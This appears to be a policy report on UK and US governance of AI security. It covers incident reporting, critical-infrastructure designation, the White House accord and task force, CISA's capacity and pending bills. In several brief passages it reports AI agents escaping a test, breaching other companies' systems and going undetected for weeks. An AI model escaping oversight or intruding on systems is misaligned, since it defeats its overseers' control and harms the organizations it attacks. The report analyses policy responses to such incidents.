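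Both outcomes remain possible until ministers write the regulations. According to Miller, in *Cyber security*, the clause lets the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. When the MP Chi Onwurah asked for an example, the minister said he might have to write to her with one. Miller, whose company monitors its own AI agents, also complains that reporting near misses would remain voluntary. On this description, the clause would cover an agent hacking a hospital but not a person stealing the weights of the agent's model.

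The government has refused a broader emergency power. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, proposed letting the state intervene if a model malfunctioned or someone turned it into a weapon. Ministers replied that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off," and that blocking a model at home would not stop people from building or misusing it elsewhere. They are right that no single switch exists. A large organization may run thousands of models and agents from different suppliers, and shutting them all down could do more damage than the fault. But this does not rule out a narrower power to cut off one dangerous agent or model from the systems it is attacking.

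Ministers also fear losing access to the best models. In early December Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds said that legally requiring developers to allow independent testing could lead them to withhold frontier models from Britain, and that having "no one to regulate" was as bad as having no regulation. The government has not committed to an AI bill or to giving its AI Security Institute a basis in law, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*. The institute tests major American models before release, but only because their developers agree to it.

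The fear is reasonable for compulsory testing, which could delay a release or expose trade secrets. It is much less reasonable for incident reporting, because telling the National Cyber Security Centre about a theft is a small burden for a developer. The large American developers have kept doing business in the European Union under stricter duties, although they have more reason to stay there because its market is several times the size of Britain's. If the final wording of the bill allows it, Britain could use the regulations it already has to write to make developers report stolen model weights within 24 hours.

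## US proposals to make AI or data centers a critical infrastructure sector

Britain and Australia have designated data centers as critical infrastructure, but not AI models. The United States has not yet decided whether to do the same. Three proposals from 2026 would add a seventeenth critical infrastructure sector. One would cover the whole AI stack, another only the largest AI data centers, and the third data centers together with cloud companies. A bill in Congress, H.R. 5927, would help AI sites get scarce supplies without creating a sector.

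### What each proposal would designate

Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed the broadest definition in an August paper. The sector would include every organization or facility whose main purpose is to develop, train, deploy or run AI, across every layer of the AI stack, including chip design and manufacturing. It would also include other infrastructure that a company builds specifically for AI computing, so a gas plant on a data center campus could belong to both the AI and energy sectors.

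The paper proposes that CISA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, first sort AI systems by how advanced they are, who uses them and how much harm they could do. It sets no size threshold. Jessica Maksimov, a co-author of the paper, told Johnson that CISA should lead the sector because it already manages eight others and can coordinate with every department.

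The lead agency would work with companies on security standards, identify the most important companies for extra attention, and help arrange financing and faster permits. Companies would have to report incidents under CISA's rule once it is final. The paper also proposes that Congress create a task force to audit AI data centers and develop enforceable standards.

The American Security Project would designate only AI data centers, also under CISA. It takes its threshold from Executive Order 14318, which President Trump issued in July 2025 to speed up construction permits. The order covers data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI work. CISA and NIST would write minimum cybersecurity standards, and the reporting rule would apply to each designated site. CISA would also lead a permanent group of the agencies responsible for water, energy, communications and data centers.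 The group would have to map how these systems depend on one another and test their defenses together.

Mark Montgomery, the retired admiral who testified at the House hearing on April 29, 2026, suggested a sector that combined data centers with cloud providers, because the same companies often own both. CyberScoop's account of this spoken suggestion includes no threshold, lead agency or list of duties. In his written testimony, Montgomery made the narrower request that CISA explain where data centers and cloud services fit within the existing communications and information technology sectors. He proposed space systems as the seventeenth sector, with NASA in the lead.

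H.R. 5927, the Securing Reliable Power for Advanced Technologies Act, would extend the Defense Production Act to designated AI projects. That 1950 law lets the president give certain orders priority with suppliers and pay for more production of scarce goods. An AI site might get its transformers sooner, while other buyers wait longer. The American Security Project presents the bill as an alternative to a presidential designation, with a different size threshold. But priority for supplies would not by itself give the industry a lead agency or require anyone to report incidents. If the bill has not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

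The three sector definitions would produce very different lists of companies, as four invented examples show.

| Example | Whole AI stack | Large AI data centers | Data centers and cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 300-megawatt campus built to train models | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A 40-megawatt cloud data center that runs banks' apps | Probably not | No | Yes |
| A developer that rents all its chips | Yes | No | No |
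| A company that designs AI chips | Yes | No | No |

The broadest definition is the only one that would cover a developer if a thief copied its model weights from a rented data center. Only Montgomery's definition would clearly cover the ordinary cloud servers whose loss stopped banking apps in the Gulf.

### Applying the four-part test

The table applies the Department of Homeland Security's four conditions for a new sector to each of the three definitions.

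| Condition | Whole AI stack | Large AI data centers | Data centers and cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent sector | Disputed | Passes | Passes |
| Debilitating if disrupted | Unproven | Disputed | Probably passes for the largest providers |
| Governance gap | Passes for models | Passes in part | Passes in part |
| Benefit from coordination | Passes | Disputed | Disputed |

Data centers make a coherent sector because they do the same job with similar equipment and face similar dangers. The AI stack is a looser group, with risks ranging from stolen passwords at developers to impure raw materials at chip factories. Many of the most important chip factories are in East Asia, where CISA has no authority. Americans for Responsible Innovation itself lists sabotage of those factories, and China's limits on exports of gallium and germanium, among the main threats. But breadth alone should not rule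 AI out, since the energy sector already includes both oil refineries and power lines.

There is much less evidence of debilitating effects than the number of examples suggests. The same paper reports that federal contracts related to AI grew by almost 150 percent in a year, to $675 million, and that the Department of Transportation uses AI to predict flight delays. The American Security Project counts more than 440 "high-impact" government uses, in which AI output is the main basis for decisions with significant effects. These figures show that AI matters to the decisions, but not what would happen if it stopped working. An agency might return to making the same decisions more slowly.

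An example from energy has the same problem. According to the Mercatus Center's *Critical Risks*, Google began using AI in 2019 to predict the output of its wind farms 36 hours ahead, which raised their revenue per megawatt-hour by 20 percent. The wind farms would earn less without the forecast but still produce power.

The better argument for designating AI models as critical infrastructure is that many organizations rely on the same few. NIST calls this an "algorithmic monoculture," in which one flaw can cause failures in many places at once. A hidden flaw could do more harm than an outage, because staff notice when a system stops. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites a review of 74 studies in health care, aviation and the military, which found that people oversee decisions less carefully when an automated system advises them.

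Cloud providers have a stronger claim to critical infrastructure status because their outages have already disrupted many other industries. The October 2025 fault in Virginia affected AT&T, Delta Air Lines, Zoom, payment apps and banks, according to Montgomery's testimony. That outage lasted less than a day and was not debilitating, but losing the same region for weeks could be.

To prove that AI meets this condition, each existing sector would have to find out how much it relies on AI. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has recommended changes to help lead agencies assess AI risks in their sectors. As of February 2026, the Department of Homeland Security expected to carry out the recommendation by the end of March 2027. The resulting assessments would be more useful to the case for designation than more data on how many people use chatbots.

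The governance gap is a stronger argument for designating AI models than for designating data centers. When the government wanted to restrict Fable 5 in June, it had to use export controls that fit the technology badly. Data centers already face several sets of federal rules. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026) lists foreign investment reviews, a Justice Department data security program, and export controls, and grid standards are coming too. These rules cover who can own a data center, who can access its data and chips, and how it operates on the grid. They do not put anyone in charge when an outage spreads from one company's data centers to hospitals and banks.

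Another gap exists where sectors meet. The American Security Project found that no federal body covers the connection between a town's water system and the data center that depends on it. The group recommends a permanent committee of the agencies involved. That committee would not require a new sector, so the president could create it first.

AI developers would probably benefit from coordination, especially against distillation. The benefit for data centers is less certain, though Robert Mayer of USTelecom, a trade group for communications companies, said at the April hearing that data centers would gain from having their own coordinating council. A council would be quicker to set up than a sector and could provide much of the benefit by itself.

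H.R. 5927 does not have to pass this test, because Congress can give special powers to any kind of project it chooses. The bill would address an equipment shortage, which is a reason to build more transformer and turbine factories but not evidence that losing an AI site would debilitate the country.

### Space systems and the bioeconomy

The government left space systems and the bioeconomy off the list of critical infrastructure sectors in 2024. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, senior officials explained that space was already part of so many sectors that a separate one did not make sense, and they thought the risks to the bioeconomy, which includes industries such as biotechnology, were not unique enough.

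The group argues that AI differs from both. It says space already had regulators, with the Defense Department responsible for military uses and the Federal Communications Commission for satellite communications. No agency has comparable authority over AI. AI also faces threats that other sectors don't: poisoned training data, stolen model weights and distillation.

The comparison with the bioeconomy fits AI models well. According to the Mercatus Center, the military's research agency, DARPA, has said that the theory of how machine learning systems can be attacked is still incomplete. An agency that is good at protecting ordinary software may therefore miss an attack on a model.

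The same argument is much weaker for data centers, whose worst dangers are familiar ones like fire, power loss and tampering with cooling. WilmerHale reports that in October 2026 attackers took control of refrigeration equipment at hundreds of French supermarkets, and affected stores had to throw food away. Data centers would need similar defenses against attacks on their cooling controls.

The comparison with space is less convincing. Officials said they left space out because it cut across many other sectors, and AI cuts across at least as many. Americans for Responsible Innovation spends much of its paper showing how deeply government, banking and energy already use AI. Its point about missing regulators does not answer that objection.

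Montgomery's written testimony offers a better answer, although it is about space. He argues that a technology's presence in many sectors is the reason to put one agency in charge of it, because every other agency sees only its own part. CISA, for example, works with satellite communications companies, but this gives it little knowledge of other space systems. Similarly, a hospital regulator and a bank regulator could each examine the same AI model without learning that the other's sector relied on it.

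AI companies could also follow the space industry and share threat information without waiting for AI to be designated a critical infrastructure sector. The space industry's information-sharing center has more than 120 members and opened a watch center in 2023, according to Visner, who chairs its board. In February 2026, CyberScoop reported that Nick Andersen, now CISA's acting director, was discussing plans for a similar center for AI.

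### Do the existing sectors already cover data centers?

Scott Algeier runs the Information Technology-Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which technology companies fund to exchange threat warnings. He told the April hearing that data centers are "integrated already into the critical infrastructure discussions," but took no position on making them a separate sector, according to CyberScoop. The center's members include data center, cloud, chip and AI companies, and data center providers have their own group within it.

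HSToday's *Agentic AI Expands Critical Infrastructure Attack Surface Beyond Governance* describes an AI framework that the Department of Homeland Security published in November 2024 for all 16 existing critical infrastructure sectors. The framework covers attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and AI that fails because of poor design.

CISA may be able to bring in AI developers without a new sector. In July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security launched ANCHOR-CI to replace the advisory council it abolished in 2025. Matt Hayden, a former assistant secretary of homeland security, told Johnson that the program lets CISA's director add individual companies to existing sectors. If he is right, CISA could put Anthropic or OpenAI in the information technology sector without waiting for the president.

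Representative Andy Ogles, who chairs the subcommittee, responded to this kind of argument in his opening remarks. He said the present system does not make clear which agency has to understand the risks to data centers, work with their owners, or lead the response to an attack, and that taking part in discussions does not settle this.

Algeier's written testimony supports Ogles on this point. CISA staff had wanted to meet the center's data center group to learn what the sites depend on, but the meetings did not happen because the staff were furloughed during a government shutdown.

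Yet adding a seventeenth sector would not have brought those staff back to work. CISA could close much of the gap by naming one team for data centers and stating publicly which sector data centers belong to. That would be an improvement, because its latest public plan for the communications sector dates from 2015. Algeier also wants CISA to assign analysts to particular sectors, so that companies know whom to call.

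Existing sectors suit AI models less well. An AI developer placed in the information technology sector would be one of thousands of companies, and the CISA staff responsible would need to know why copied model weights are more dangerous than a stolen customer list. CISA could hire people with this knowledge whether or not AI had its own sector, but a separate sector would make the need for them harder to overlook.

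### A new sector without the staff to run it

Skeptics can reasonably argue that adding another sector would be largely symbolic if CISA, which is already short of staff, can't properly support its current ones.

The federal government is already behind on its existing critical infrastructure work. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants AI included in a national risk plan that the government is supposed to issue every two years. The government promised the first of those plans for 2025 but had not published it by April 2026, according to Montgomery's testimony. The last finished national plan dates from 2013. Algeier testified at the same hearing that industry councils had not met with their lead agencies for more than a year.

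Supporters of designation have anticipated this problem. The American Security Project asks for more money and staff for CISA alongside the new sector, and Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to build up the government's capacity to coordinate. In *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*, Geller (2026) reported in September that CISA was setting up its new structure for working with industry. These are good plans, but Congress should provide the money before the president announces the sector, or the same staff will have to cover more companies.

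Bob Kolasky, who once ran CISA's National Risk Management Center, told Johnson that the 16 sectors are "all over the place in terms of how they're functioning," so telling AI companies to work like the others would not mean much. For example, electricity and chemical companies are both designated critical infrastructure but have very different security rules.

AI could avoid the problems of sectors that work badly. Americans for Responsible Innovation suggests a short list of especially important companies, which would be easier to manage than a sector with thousands of members. Kolasky expects the government to designate OpenAI, Anthropic and data center operators eventually, so his objection is mainly to doing it carelessly.

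### Which agency would lead

Hayden predicts that agencies would fight over an AI sector. He went through the same argument over space, where the whole government had to agree on one lead agency. He notes that the Commerce and Treasury departments have recently played larger roles in AI.

Events in 2026 make his prediction plausible. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* describes a struggle between the Commerce Department, the intelligence agencies and officials who sided with industry in the weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Trump abandoned an executive order at the last minute, and announcements about testing models disappeared from NIST's website. If those agencies could not agree on testing during a security scare, they may not agree on a permanent lead agency.

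Maksimov answers that CISA's job is already to coordinate across departments. A more practical answer is that one agency can protect an industry while another regulates it, as with nuclear power. CISA could help AI companies prevent theft while Commerce tested their models. The agencies would still have to decide in advance which one a company should call first in an emergency.

### Benefits before duties

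Companies could also receive the benefits of designation long before they had any new duties. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress created to improve the country's cyber defenses, proposed a "bargain." Operators of critical infrastructure would get government help and some protection from lawsuits in return for reporting incidents to CISA, as PubKGroup's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI* explains.

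Designation as critical infrastructure would at first bring AI companies more benefits than obligations, as it has for data centers in Britain, because CISA's reporting rule was still being finalized in September, according to Geller.

Some supporters of designation want the duties to stay light. SC Media's commentary *The government must designate AI as critical infrastructure sooner rather than later* says the status should not become a "regulatory hammer" that slows the use of AI. It prefers flexible goals to detailed checklists, which go out of date quickly. That preference makes sense for technical settings, but not for basic duties. A rule requiring companies to report stolen model weights within a day, for example, would not go out of date when the next model came out.

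Algeier raises a different concern about reporting. His center and the industry's coordinating council told the government that the draft rule was too broad and would send CISA more information than it could process. Adding AI companies to that rule would make the overload worse. Limiting reports to a short list of serious events, such as stolen model weights or an agent breaking into another company's computers, would make them far fewer and more useful.

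Americans for Responsible Innovation and the American Security Project both address the fear of a one-sided deal by pairing designation with security standards. This approach is weak because the president could grant the status alone, but making the standards enforceable would probably require Congress. It would be safer to make the most valuable benefits conditional, so that an AI company could get faster permits or priority for transformers only after passing a security audit and accepting a duty to report.

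Congress could also license frontier models directly. Licensing would suit the risk of a model harming other people, and several pending bills would let the government stop a dangerous release. But the rules might not prevent breaches like those by OpenAI's agents unless they covered internal testing as well as release. Licensing also would not help a hospital that lost its AI service in a data center fire. The hospital would need a backup and someone to call, which critical infrastructure designation might help provide.

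### The administration's position since September 2026

The administration has not adopted any of these proposals. Its clearest statement on the question came from Andersen at an airport security conference, before the August paper. According to GovCIO Media & Research's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*, he described AI as a capability that depends on infrastructure and said the data centers and communications networks that make it work are "probably critical." He also said CISA was moving from classifying whole industries to protecting the particular systems whose loss would do the most damage.

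Andersen's view supports designating data centers rather than the whole AI stack, but it is not conclusive. Banking also depends on other companies' power, networks and computers, yet it has its own sector because the country needs the service. AI would deserve its own sector too if vital functions came to depend on it and could not switch to an alternative in time.

Since September the White House has relied on coordination and voluntary commitments. AI companies signed safety commitments late that month. On October 4 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, critical infrastructure providers and others, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton leads it, and none of its four named leaders comes from CISA or the Commerce Department. Trump has said he will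 not hinder the industry's growth, which makes a designation with strict duties unlikely for now.

CISA's new strategy is consistent with Andersen's remarks. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*, reported that the agency will spend a year reviewing its services. CISA is not well placed to take on a new sector while it reconsiders its current services, although the review could help it decide what AI companies and data centers need.

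The task force met on November 12 and discussed how to get critical sectors to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal trouble, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Its vice chair, Emil Michael, also described progress on national standards for developers to report safety incidents. Making those standards compulsory could do more to speed up warnings like the one Australia waited for than creating a new critical infrastructure sector would.

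A more immediate problem is that the 2015 law protecting companies when they share information about cyber threats was due to expire in December, as CNA reported in mid-November. Algeier, Mayer and the American Security Project want Congress to renew it for the long term. If it lapses, companies will have less reason to share warnings, whichever sector they belong to.

The administration could formally consider AI in the required five-year review of the sector list. That review was due in November 2026 if the five years run from the department's November 2021 report, but not until 2028 if they run from the recommendations the president received in late 2023.

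## Who would lead a US response: the White House task force, CISA and Congress

No US law puts one official in charge of an emergency involving both power infrastructure and AI models, and several agencies would each handle part of it. Since June 2026 the White House has added arrangements for AI that rely on voluntary cooperation and are mostly led from outside CISA.

| Job | Who leads in early December 2026 | Power to give companies orders |
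|---|---|---|
| Dealing with AI companies | White House task force | None announced |
| Testing models before release | National Security Agency (NSA), with CISA and others | None; companies volunteer |
| Fixing software flaws that AI finds | Treasury Department, through a clearinghouse | None; companies volunteer |
| Protecting critical infrastructure | CISA, with the other lead agencies | Very little for CISA |
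| Restricting foreign access to models | Commerce Department | Export controls |
| Keeping the grid running | Grid operators, FERC and the Energy Department | Electricity law |
| Catching intruders | FBI and Justice Department | Warrants and prosecution |

### The accord on "Super Intelligence"

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name covers all AI, because Trump has told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence." Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that this does not change the legal definition.

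The signers came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the document, which commits each company to four layers of controls:

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and keep them from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator that checks them independently.
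4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

Trump called the accord "morally binding," but nobody can enforce it in court. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it created no new regulatory requirements. The signers accepted that it may make sense to write the four steps into law later.

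The dates came from a December 3 meeting between the companies and the task force, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a process for implementing the internal controls. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027. The companies made a weaker commitment on their board committees, which they "will aim" to have meet by the same date.

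Speed is the best argument for this approach. If the companies keep to the schedule, they will have auditors three months after signing. By contrast, Congress ordered an incident reporting rule in 2022, and companies are still waiting for it. But the auditors will report to each company's board, and the accord names no government agency that must be told about a serious problem. A board could learn that an agent had broken into a hospital's network and take weeks to tell anyone.

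The accord also leaves out much of the AI stack. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, among those who attended the White House meeting but did not sign. Their companies are two of the three largest cloud providers. Even with their signatures, the accord would have done little to protect against a fire or a blackout, because all of its four layers concern how models behave.

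### The task force and the missing agency

Trump announced the task force, the Super Intelligence Force, five days after the signing. CNA describes it as a group of advisers who will help shape policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and Emil Michael, who runs technology at the Defense Department, is vice chair. The task force has also begun to speak for the government on technical risks. After the December meeting, the White House said the task force and the companies had reiterated the government's view that AI companies' recent discoveries in cryptography pose no "immediate and widespread threat."

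Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reported on November 2 that public discussions of the task force had left CISA out. Experts told him that without the agency, the task force could have trouble working with infrastructure operators. CISA already has advisers in ten regions and staff who scan utilities' networks for weaknesses. An intelligence director has better information about foreign hackers but no comparable contact with local water plants, whose managers may not want to describe their plants' flaws to an intelligence official.

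Public accounts of the task force don't mention CISA, but the agency's staff may take part in private, and Trump's executive order of June 2 gave it a formal role in testing models. An operator relying only on those accounts would not know whether to call CISA or the task force first.

The administration originally planned a bigger role for the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a center under the department for sharing AI threat information, according to SC Media's *AI-powered cyber defenses for critical infrastructure advanced by Trump ‘action plan’*. A year later, the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities led by the Treasury Department.

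Gold Eagle is meant to keep companies from wasting effort on the same flaws. AI developers, security firms, utilities and banks report the flaws they find, and engineers from industry and government confirm them, rank them and work on repairs. Gold (2026), in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*, lists Homeland Security and the Pentagon as Treasury's partners. Reuters' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says* instead reports that Trump told the Pentagon, the NSA and the National Cyber Director's office to set it up with Treasury. Officials declined to name the companies involved. Treasury knows banks well, but a rural hospital whose software fails has little reason to think of contacting it.

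The June order also asks developers to give the government their strongest models up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The NSA decides which models qualify, using a classified benchmark it is building with CISA and NIST. A clause quoted in Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) rules out using the order to create mandatory licensing.

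Under the same order, officials help developers choose those trusted partners. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, warned that the government could use such a role against companies it was in conflict with, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. By then, the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which barred defense contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic had sued. Londoño's concern is a good reason to include written criteria and a quick appeal in any law that lets officials block a model.

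### CISA's staff, money and strategy

CISA would currently be a weak leader, even if the White House chose it. In his April testimony, Montgomery cited CISA's own finding that 40 percent of jobs in key mission areas were vacant, and judged that the agency was operating at less than half its capacity. The president's budget proposal for fiscal year 2027 would cut another $707 million. The roughly 400 hires the White House announced in November would replace about two-fifths of the staff CISA has lost since January 2025.

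The agency is also looking to recruit generalists rather than sector specialists. "I need people that can pivot from day to day," Acting Director Nick Andersen told reporters in September. Geller (2026), in *CISA looks to recruit general infrastructure security experts rather than sector-focused advisers*, attributed this preference to limited resources. A generalist can help a school district one day and a port the next, which suits most of CISA's work, but the agency would still need a few AI specialists to handle an intrusion at a model developer.

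Companies again have a formal setting for confidential talks with the government. ANCHOR-CI, which replaced the suspended advisory council in July, has four types of councils, according to ExecutiveGov (2026). But companies that stopped sharing information during the 16-month gap have to decide that it is safe to start again.

CISA set out its plans in October in a strategy called *CISA 2030: Defend, Harden, Prevail*. Help Net Security's *CISA lays out plan to push cyber adversaries out* describes the three parts:

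- "Defend" covers finding intruders, improving software security and securing new technologies, including "superintelligence."
- "Harden" uses intelligence and data about infrastructure to decide where help would do the most good.
- "Prevail" covers regional advisers, exercises and emergency communications, including satellite links for use when ordinary networks fail.

CISA gave itself 60 days to start reviewing its services, 180 days (until spring 2027) to produce a plan for carrying out the strategy, and a year to report on progress. A separate CISA program, CI Fortify, is closer to what a utility would need during a cyberattack because it helps operators isolate and restore their systems.

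The administration's case for these changes starts with speed and competition. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the text of the June order, credits American leadership in AI to the industry's talent and to the government's refusal to burden it with regulation. Trump dropped an earlier draft with a 90-day review because he feared it would make American companies lose their lead over China. The administration also argues that passive defense has failed, so a smaller CISA should hunt for intruders in the most important systems and leave more of the rest to states and companies.

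Volt Typhoon spent years inside American networks, which supports the argument about hunting. But searching thousands of utilities takes many skilled people, and the administration proposed the $707 million cut six months before CISA adopted the strategy. As in Britain, the case against requiring incident reports is much weaker than the case against regulating releases.

### The reporting rule

CISA has not finished its reporting rule under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). The draft would require a company to report a serious incident within 72 hours of when it reasonably believes one has occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. The company would not have to report again if it had told another federal agency that has an agreement with CISA. Poireault (2026) notes that CISA would also gain the power to subpoena companies.

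CISA missed a September target for the final CIRCIA rule on cyber incident reporting and sent it to the White House for review on October 1. The rule was still under review on November 11, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected effective date. Until the rule takes effect, CIRCIA doesn't require most private companies to report anything.

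Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026) reports that CISA estimated the draft rule would cover about 316,000 organizations. Large AI developers would probably be among them because they belong to the information technology sector.

CISA improved its voluntary reporting form on November 9 and now asks victims to describe an attack in the terms of MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalog of hackers' methods. Shared terms make it easier to notice that an intruder at an AI company behaved like one at a utility, but only if both victims submit the form.

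### Legal protection that expires on December 11

A company that warns others about an attack takes some legal risk. Competitors who share information can face antitrust claims, and a customer's lawyer might use the warning as evidence of carelessness. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduces these risks. According to Brown (2026), in *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, the Act's terms include an antitrust exemption, confidential treatment of business information and protection for lawyers' advice.

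The cyber information-sharing law originally ran for ten years. It lapsed during the fall 2025 government shutdown and again in early 2026, and Congress later renewed it retroactively. The current extension ends on December 11. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) quotes industry groups who warned in July that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally at risk" without the law. Retroactive renewal protects companies afterward, but a cautious lawyer cannot count on it during a lapse.

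Most of Congress supports a long renewal of the cyber information-sharing law. The House's version of the annual defense bill would extend it through 2035, and 35 business associations asked negotiators to keep that provision, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026). The main obstacle is Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee and wants any long renewal to include a free speech provision, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

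The outcome now depends partly on an unrelated dispute over the war with Iran. On December 3, Senate leaders began moving a large bill that would fund the government and might include the defense bill. They had not released its text, according to Richman's *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill* (2026). Democrats want the bill to limit military operations against Iran. Senator John Kennedy, one of the Republicans involved, described the negotiations as "90% there" in Jewish Insider's *Congressional Republicans receptive to a deal with Dems to limit scope* (2026).

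If the talks fail, government funding will run out on the same day as the law. Companies could lose their protection for sharing warnings just as a shutdown sends home some of the CISA staff who receive them.

### What Congress would add

Members of Congress have proposed several laws that would replace voluntary cooperation with legal requirements, but none has passed. The proposals differ most in whether officials could only examine a model or could also stop it.

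| Proposal | Who would lead | What developers must provide | What officials could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure AI Act | NSA, with a board based at NIST | Model weights and software at least 21 days before release | Nothing |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | Reports of covered incidents within 15 days | A running system |
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Independent audits, transparency reports and incident reports | Dangerous models |
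| MONITOR Act | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Advanced models, for approval before release | Any such release without approval |
| SAFE AI Act | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Access for government evaluators working inside the company | Dangerous models, and growth in capability beyond set limits |

Senator Mark Warner introduced the Secure AI Act in July as part of a larger package. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) explains that under the bill, the NSA would test each model and offer advice, but the developer could release it without following the advice or waiting for the tests to finish. A developer that refused access would pay at least $100,000 a day while the model was on sale. The NSA would learn what a model can do before criminals and foreign governments did, but it would also hold the weights of every leading model,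 which would make the agency an even more valuable target for spies.

Another bill in Warner's package would require data centers that need at least 25 megawatts to report their water and electricity use, backup power and stored fuel, and the government would publish the information every year. Emergency planners need those figures, but information about fuel stocks, like the exact locations of sites in Texas, should go only to officials.

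Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. The bill would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after an incident. Companies that defy an emergency order could face penalties of $20 million a day.

Yet the bill might not have covered the breach that prompted it, in which OpenAI's models, one of them unreleased, escaped from a test. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and applies only to systems that a company offers to others. The bill's 15-day reporting deadline is also far too long for a warning, although a company could report sooner.

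The other three proposals are broader. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) finds that each would let the government block dangerous models while leaving stronger state laws in place. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the original FRONTIER Act in July with four colleagues from both parties (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). That version would have barred states from adding their own rules on audits and incident reporting. Trahan's revision of November 19 would keep state laws with stronger protections, but it still sets no binding federal safety standards.

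Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to licensing. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, which the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2026) announced on November 19 with Representatives Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer. The draft would make developers liable when their models unintentionally harm third parties. That would give companies a financial reason to find an escaped agent quickly. OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to do so in Australia. Most of the draft's measures would not start until 18 months after it became law.

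All three would put the new regulator in Commerce, so CISA could go on helping developers without also policing them.

These bills, too, will lapse in January unless Congress passes them first. Democrats will then hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That is enough to pass a bill in the House, but if every member voted, overriding a veto would take about 31 more votes there and 11 more in the Senate. Some incoming committee leaders are resisting a special House panel on AI because it would take work from their own committees.

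AI companies have instead suggested an industry body modeled on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has discussed the idea with them, according to King & Spalding. Such a body could hire experts at industry salaries, but it would need independent leaders and a duty to pass urgent warnings to the government.

States have acted sooner. Tam notes in *United States* that California has required large developers to report critical incidents since January 2026, and that New York's law takes effect in January 2027. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.

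### A grid disturbance and an intruder on the same morning

A hypothetical incident shows how today's rules fit together. One morning in early December 2026, a power line fault in northern Virginia makes data centers drawing 3,000 megawatts switch to backup power. An AI developer is training a model on rented chips in one of those data centers.

That same morning, the developer's security staff discover that an intruder has been using an engineer's account. The account has access to the software that assigns work to the chips and to the weights of the company's best public model, which hospitals use. Nobody knows whether the intruder copied the weights or whether the two events are connected.

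| Time | Who must receive notice | Who can give orders | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | PJM, from the utility; possibly the Energy Department | PJM and the utility, over the grid | A duty to tell PJM about the intruder |
| One day | No federal agency, from the developer | The Energy Secretary, over power supply; the FBI, with a warrant | Power to make the developer report or accept help |
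| One week | The European Union, if the intruder took the weights and the developer has signed the EU's code | The same officials, and Commerce over foreign access | Power to require a warning to hospitals, or a check before the chips restart |

In the first hour, the grid side of the response works fairly well. The utility and PJM talk to each other constantly, and federal rules require utilities to report some serious disturbances to the Energy Department within an hour. PJM can tell power plants to cut their output.

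PJM cannot see what the chips were doing. If the intruder had made the chips' power use swing before the fault, the developer's records would show it, and PJM would want to know before allowing the load back. But the developer has no duty to tell PJM and may not realize that the records matter. CISA won't learn of either event unless someone chooses to report it.

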